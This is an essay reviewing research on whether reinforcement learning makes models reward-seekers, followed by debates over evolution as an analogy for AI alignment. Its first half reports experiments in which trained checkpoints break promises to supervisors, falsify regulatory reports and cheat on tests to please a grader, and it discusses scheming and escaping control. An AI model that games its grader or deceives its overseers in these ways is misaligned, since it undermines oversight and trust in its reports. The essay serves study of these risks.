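Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked instead for reward-seeking that RL might produce without anyone planting it. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it thinks its grader rewards. They agree with Turner that a model can earn high reward without having a concept of reward, so high scores can't show whether a model is reward-seeking. A reward-seeker also looks just like an aligned model whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

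*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes in full a method that changes what a model believes about its grader and tests whether its behaviour follows. The researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and forum threads in which the grader preferred one harmless coding style and users preferred another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If, for example, the first copy wrote in the first style 80 per cent of the time and the second copy did so 30 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

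Several details of the design rule out other explanations. A helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too, so the documents always include someone whose preference conflicts with the grader's. They describe what each party likes but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no example to copy. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test and give the answer the testers appear to want.

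To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version favoured the party it was trained to please. But on three other evaluations, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think that this version had learned its preference less firmly, and that the original model already favoured the grader.

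They then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, and the results were mixed on the other two.

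Their most striking test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't finish its coding task without it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When the preferences were reversed, it broke the promise 9 per cent of the time. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

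The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded task completion barely changed its behaviour, but those saying that the grader rewarded honesty mostly stopped the lying, even though they also said that the developers wanted the task finished.

The gap also grew in models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b it rose from 33 to 86 points, but in another open model, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after this kind of RL, but did not find the effect.

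### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, offers a toy model of when reward-seeking should spread. In each attempt at a task, the network either thinks about how to satisfy the grader or relies on ordinary skill. Training strengthens whichever approach scores better, and both can improve with practice. What a network learns on one task may also carry over to others.

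An example with invented numbers shows how training on varied tasks could favour reward-seeking. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 is reward-seeking at first, and that each round of training raises the odds by 10 per cent while such attempts score higher. After about 73 rounds, they would make up half of all attempts. If the network trains on a single task and its ordinary skill catches up after 20 rounds, reward-seeking stalls at about 7 attempts in 1,000. If the training is instead spread over ten unrelated tasks, the network has practised each one only about seven times by round 73, so its ordinary skill hasn't caught up on any of them. But the habit of thinking about the grader carries over between tasks, so all 73 rounds have strengthened it.

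This relies on reward-seeking giving an advantage on average and carrying over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. *Physics of RL* describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way never helps a reward-seeker. One commenter added that arithmetic also carries over well but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several RL set-ups and models. They write that most arguments about such pressures are still qualitative, and that measurements would give researchers common ground for testing them. Such measurements could be used to test the hypothesis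 in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. A difference in the amount or variety of training might explain why the results for o3 and Olmo 3 differed, but so might many other differences between the models.

### From reward-seeking to scheming

Turner wrote in 2024 that nobody had ever used RL to train a system that intentionally seeks to maximise reward, but these results have made that claim out of date. Højmark and colleagues picked out one example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. The checkpoint noticed a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. Turner's underlying point still holds, since the Olmo 3 results suggest that RL doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Bostrom was wrong to treat reward-seeking as part of what RL is, but RL does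 seem able to cause it.

This evidence is mixed for Belrose and Pope's position. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular kinds of situation, which is close to the reductionist picture of habits triggered by context. But the late checkpoint changed its behaviour to suit a newly planted belief about the grader, much as an agent with a goal would, although the documents had described situations similar to the test. Belrose and Pope also argued that systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet are aimed at the right things in every sense that matters in practice. A model that keeps its promises only while it believes the grader rewards honesty is a problem for that view, because developers can change a grader without meaning to change the model's aims.

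The results don't vindicate the counting argument either. The case for expecting reward-seeking is that a single strategy scores well under almost any grader, which doesn't depend on the number of possible goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that do as well as possible in training, but calls it "far from certain" that any of them will arise. One reason for doubt is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable, so that cheating no longer means defying them. According to Redwood's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely write test answers directly into their code or play down problems to score well, though not yet very coherently.

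Højmark and colleagues say that their definition of reward-seeking doesn't distinguish a model that just wants a high score from a schemer, which seeks a high score to protect some other goal, and that both should produce the same gap in their test. So the o3 results are good evidence that RL can increase reward-seeking, but they don't show whether any of it was scheming.

*Physics of RL* calls reward-seeking a necessary condition for deceptive alignment, so growth in reward-seeking would be at least a step toward it. One commenter replied that a model with a slightly wrong goal might act deceptively as part of an effective strategy, without ever thinking about reward. Another answered that a model trying to keep training from changing its goals does have to reason about how training works, but that a model trying only to pass a safety evaluation might not.

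The two kinds of reward-seeker should behave differently when they believe that a grader is still scoring them but that the score can no longer affect anything else. A model whose goal is the score itself would keep trying to get a high one, while a schemer would have no reason to.

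## What human evolution shows about AI training

The experiments on reward-seeking used existing models. People who worry about far more capable AI often look to human evolution instead, because natural selection is an earlier case of a blind process producing general intelligence. They draw two separate arguments from evolution.

One argument from evolution is that AIs won't share their developers' aims, just as humans don't share evolution's "goal" of copying genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects this reasoning but partly agrees with its conclusion.

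The other is about abilities. Human civilisation developed in a tiny fraction of the time that natural selection took to produce human brains. If gradient descent likewise produces a learning process inside an AI that is much faster than gradient descent itself, the AI's abilities could increase suddenly while the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Proponents call this the sharp left turn.

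Both arguments usually treat evolution as a statistical precedent, a past case used to estimate the odds for the next one. Evolution can also prove that something is possible, or illustrate a mechanism that we have other reasons to expect in AI. Differences between evolution and AI training can make evolution a poor precedent without weakening the proof of possibility. They weaken the illustration only if they affect the mechanism.

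### Pope's account of the human jump

Pope attributes the jump in human abilities to culture. An animal's brain learns throughout its life, but that learning is lost when the animal dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture changed this by letting children start from part of what their parents had learned.

By Pope's rough estimate, a brain that updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, the time that natural selection takes to make one. Even if culture preserves only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. Pope thinks this speedup didn't require a sudden improvement in brains, because they had been improving smoothly and this mattered little until people could accumulate knowledge.

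He argues that AI developers have no comparable gain to make. A developer who copied evolution would train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the training procedure and start again. Real developers put most of their computing power into a single large run. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest, so recovering that computing power would not produce a large gain.

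To repeat the human jump for the same reasons, Pope says, a developer would have to:

- deliberately create an inner learner whose own training objective doesn't mention human values;
- give it billions of times as much optimisation power as the outer process that shapes it;
- let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers can learn almost nothing from that. He concludes that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump and it doesn't apply to AI, we have no reason to mention evolution when forecasting AI progress, even as an illustration.

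Pope still thinks fast progress is possible. AIs could contribute to AI research until progress becomes self-reinforcing, or they could seek out training data that gives them new abilities, such as by gathering and analysing biological data much faster than human scientists do. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance. He also expects alignment methods to keep working through such progress. He lists eight methods and eleven recent technical advances, and predicts no catastrophic conflict between any method and any advance, though he wants researchers to check. The data route worries him more, because repeated rounds of training on AI-selected data could move a model away from human values.

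### Objections to the account

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope's three conditions demand too much. He argued that an inner learner is just as dangerous if developers create it by accident, and that it doesn't need to be billions of times stronger than the outer process, only strong enough to escape its control. Both points are true of sudden jumps in general, but Pope's conditions describe a repeat of the human jump, and he allows for other kinds.

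Mowshowitz has a better case against Pope's treatment of those other routes. AIs that improve AI research or collect data for their successors do roughly what human culture did. If an AI could do a researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies, research might accelerate by orders of magnitude, and he would count that as a sharp enough turn. Culture is a reasonable illustration of this kind of feedback but a poor precedent for the size of the jump, because if Pope is right about the cause, much of the human jump came from recovering learning that had previously been lost.

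Another critic doubts that evolution would have left such a valuable gain unused until humans arrived. Animals already pass on a good deal outside their genes, through imitation, parental teaching, chemical signals before birth and altered surroundings such as beaver dams. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10 per cent of neurons fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggests a large capacity for learning by imitation.

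The critic suggests that culture may instead have started a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread and competed across many brains and people discovered fire, symbolic language and trade. The decisive step might then have been a lucky discovery rather than an increase in how much parents could pass on to their children. A process that depends on lucky discoveries is more likely to jump suddenly.

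One reader replied that a beaver's dam only shapes the surroundings and won't last many generations, and that imitation copies an action without the reason for it. This supports a modest version of Pope's account, in which animals pass things on but don't build on them. But his conclusion requires that we understand the human jump, which the reply doesn't establish. A commenter under his essay also pointed out that complex agricultural societies pulled rapidly ahead of other human groups that already had culture, so the loss of learning at death can't be the whole explanation.

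The critic also thinks AI systems could still gain from retaining more of what they learn. If someone explains a new idea to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat window, the model can no longer use that idea. This resembles the loss Pope describes in animals, although developers can recover some of it by training new models on the output of old ones. None of this makes a sharp left turn likely. The critic shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, and uncertainty about why human capabilities jumped is a weak basis for predicting that AI capabilities will.

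Others complained that Pope had answered the wrong argument. They argued that the sharp left turn happens when an AI reaches roughly human-level ability and can reflect, deceive and have insights nobody has had before. Pope's explanation of culture doesn't refute this version of the argument, which doesn't rely on evidence from evolution.

### Whether humans missed a target

Pope agrees that human values have diverged almost entirely from genetic fitness, but he denies that this resembles an AI that behaves well in training and badly after release. Each person's brain learns throughout life from its own rewards and prediction errors, so ancestral and modern humans are different training runs, not one system trained in the ancestral environment and deployed in the modern one. The AI equivalent would be training two fresh copies of a system on different data and finding that they behave differently.

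Mowshowitz doesn't find this reassuring, because if values depend so heavily on what each learner encounters, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data by new methods may keep producing systems with new values. That is a reason to worry about the choice of training data, but not to expect a system to change its behaviour once training ends.

He also objects to the phrase "no evidence". If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and humans had consciously devoted themselves to spreading their genes, he says it would be crazy not to change our expectations about AI at all. If that history would have made us less worried, the actual history should make us more worried.

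A commenter on his post defends Pope by comparing what the same cause would predict for AI and for humans. If reinforcement learning simply produces agents that do what they were trained to do, that would be good news about AI. It would also predict that modern humans behave very differently from their ancestors, because each generation learns from different data.

Both sides can be right, because an expected result should change our beliefs much less than a surprising one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humans had a 99 per cent chance of drifting away from genetic fitness if training tends to miss its target, and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. Someone who began with even odds that training tends to miss should be 51 per cent confident of it after seeing the drift. Had humans not drifted, their confidence should have fallen to about 17 per cent. Evolution would then be evidence,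 as Mowshowitz says, but very weak evidence. The underlying disagreement is about how surprising the drift would be if training doesn't tend to miss, which is hard to settle from a single case.

The single case may also be less clear than it looks. The critic who questioned Pope's biology thinks natural selection kept brains mostly aligned in every species except ours, so counting species would favour the optimists. Humans also limited family size through infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have smaller families than farmers.

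Evolution works better as proof that misalignment is possible. Humans show that a selection process can produce capable agents that don't care about what it selects for. One commenter would cite evolution to anyone who believes misalignment is impossible in reinforcement learning, though he or she thinks it is too unlike AI to be much use otherwise. But few people in this dispute believe that misalignment is impossible, and the game-playing agent that ran right instead of pursuing the coin is a more direct example.

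### Fodor's frog and falling birth rates

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope present evolution as a success. They begin with an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor about a frog that snaps at flies. If most little black dots around the frog are flies, aiming at black dots feeds it as well as aiming at flies, so natural selection can't favour either target. Someone can always invent another target that would have fed the frog equally well, however varied its surroundings. Fodor concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection.

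Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in blaming Fodor's assumption that the frog has an exact inner goal. They think goals only summarise behaviour, so neither evolution nor SGD has to get such a goal right. Each only has to produce systems that behave properly in the situations they are likely to meet.

A commenter found this claim remarkable when fertility had fallen to 0.78 children per woman in Korea and 1.0 in China, with many people choosing to have few children or none. Belrose and Pope could answer that our ancestors were unlikely to encounter anything like modern Seoul. But that answer defends their claim only for familiar conditions, and the worry about AI is mostly about unfamiliar ones. A frog in a tank of black pellets, for example, may snap at them whether or not it ever had a precise goal.

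Birth rates therefore illustrate how behaviour can depend on cues that once went with success and no longer do. This mechanism doesn't require goal realism. It also doesn't show how often or how badly an AI would go wrong, and Pope's point about separate training runs still applies to any attempt to estimate that from human history.

Turner thinks that much of the classic case for AI risk consists of analogies to evolution. When he reread Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, he decided that many of the arguments were "secretly vague analogies and intuitions about evolution". He objects to carrying a conclusion from one process to another without showing that the causes match. A commenter elsewhere suggested testing the analogy by asking whether evolution helps to predict anything else about training. It doesn't help to distinguish between common variants of gradient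 descent, for example, so the commenter asked why anyone should trust a prediction of doom based on it. *Against most AI risk analogies* adds that people who worry about AI readily criticise other analogies, such as comparing AI to a toaster.

### The exchange over the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the goals argument to a much larger audience in 2025. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases it in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, knowing that natural selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other conditions. The examples include peacocks' taste for huge tails and the human taste for ice cream, sucralose and contraceptive sex, all of which would have been hard to foresee.

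Sucralose is an awkward example of humans departing from evolution's "goal". *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* points out that evolution favoured reproduction, not eating calories for their own sake. Where food is plentiful, a taste for sugar leads to obesity, which harms health and fertility, so a calorie-free sweetener brings people closer to that goal. The example still shows how a drive can outlast the conditions that made it useful, but it doesn't show a drive becoming disastrous when people acquire new technology.

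Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) raised a more fundamental objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Natural selection can alter only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and none of what an organism learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly adjusts every parameter of the network. Evolution is therefore more like training a procedure that will later train a network, and it is unsurprising if the final network's quirks are hard to predict when it is shaped so indirectly.

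Barnett and colleagues, of the AI company Mechanize, think human learning is a closer parallel to AI training than evolution is, because learning directly changes the connections that determine behaviour. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. Pope had made a similar argument, adding that humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their own values.

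This seriously weakens evolution as a precedent, but the parallel with children also has a weakness, because a child begins with a human brain and human rewards and an AI doesn't. A member of MIRI's staff also pointed out in a comment thread that people sometimes learn to satisfy their parents and teachers without adopting their values.

Yudkowsky and Soares had already accepted the difference between genomes and parameters in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book. They put the human genome at about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and think this limit helped make people kind. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A few genes couldn't encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so building people who really were good friends was a simple solution. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in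 a model, which makes that solution less necessary. A model can learn to predict what a kind person would say without becoming kind, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without becoming drunk.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, another supplement, traces friendship to the need for tribal allies and describes general goodwill as the product of shortcuts that evolution took at a particular stage. If this is right, human kindness is no reason to expect kind AIs. The ice cream argument depends on natural selection being too crude to instil its target, but this one depends on gradient descent being precise enough to produce the right behaviour without the motive we hoped for. It also requires gradient descent to favour simple solutions much less strongly than natural selection does. That is hard to reconcile with Hubinger's case for scheming, in which training favours schemers because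 their goals are simple. If gradient descent does strongly favour simple solutions, real kindness might be the simple solution for an AI too.

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog listed five differences between evolution and AI training, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, defended the book against them. One difference was that evolution selected for fitness, not for organisms that cared about fitness. Harms replied that reinforcement learning also rewards what an agent does, not what it believes. Asked what in an AI corresponds to the human liking for sex, he listed habits that go with good performance in training but would make bad ultimate goals, such as being polite, ending with a question and telling people what they want to hear.

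Harms concedes that developers can anticipate new conditions and train for them, while natural selection couldn't prepare anyone for condoms. He calls this an important difference but doubts that developers will use their foresight well enough. He imagines an uploaded human who has altered their own mind to want only to do accountancy, and says that almost nothing in a language model's training prepares it to deal with such a being.

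Animal breeding looks like a better comparison for AI training than natural selection once we allow for a designer with foresight. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* makes this case with dogs, whose breeders controlled the animals' surroundings much as developers choose a model's training text and rewards. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, applied the comparison to humans. He thinks that if the smartest and friendliest people carefully bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, it would plausibly work until the humans they bred were far more capable than anyone alive today.

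The same member of MIRI's staff, speaking personally, answered that tigers can be bright orange because their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Breeders who wanted pugs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. On this view, AI training shapes whatever developers can check and leaves everything else free to vary. A critic replied that developers can specify billions of examples of correct behaviour, which gives them far more control than any breeder has, and that nobody could breed a dog to speak English.

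The tiger illustrates well a mechanism that AI training shares, because developers and automatic graders, like the tiger's prey, miss things. But prey could influence a tiger's colour only through what they saw, whereas a network's inductive biases also shape its behaviour where nobody checks. How dangerous the unchecked behaviour is likely to be depends on those biases, which we can't learn about from tigers or human history.
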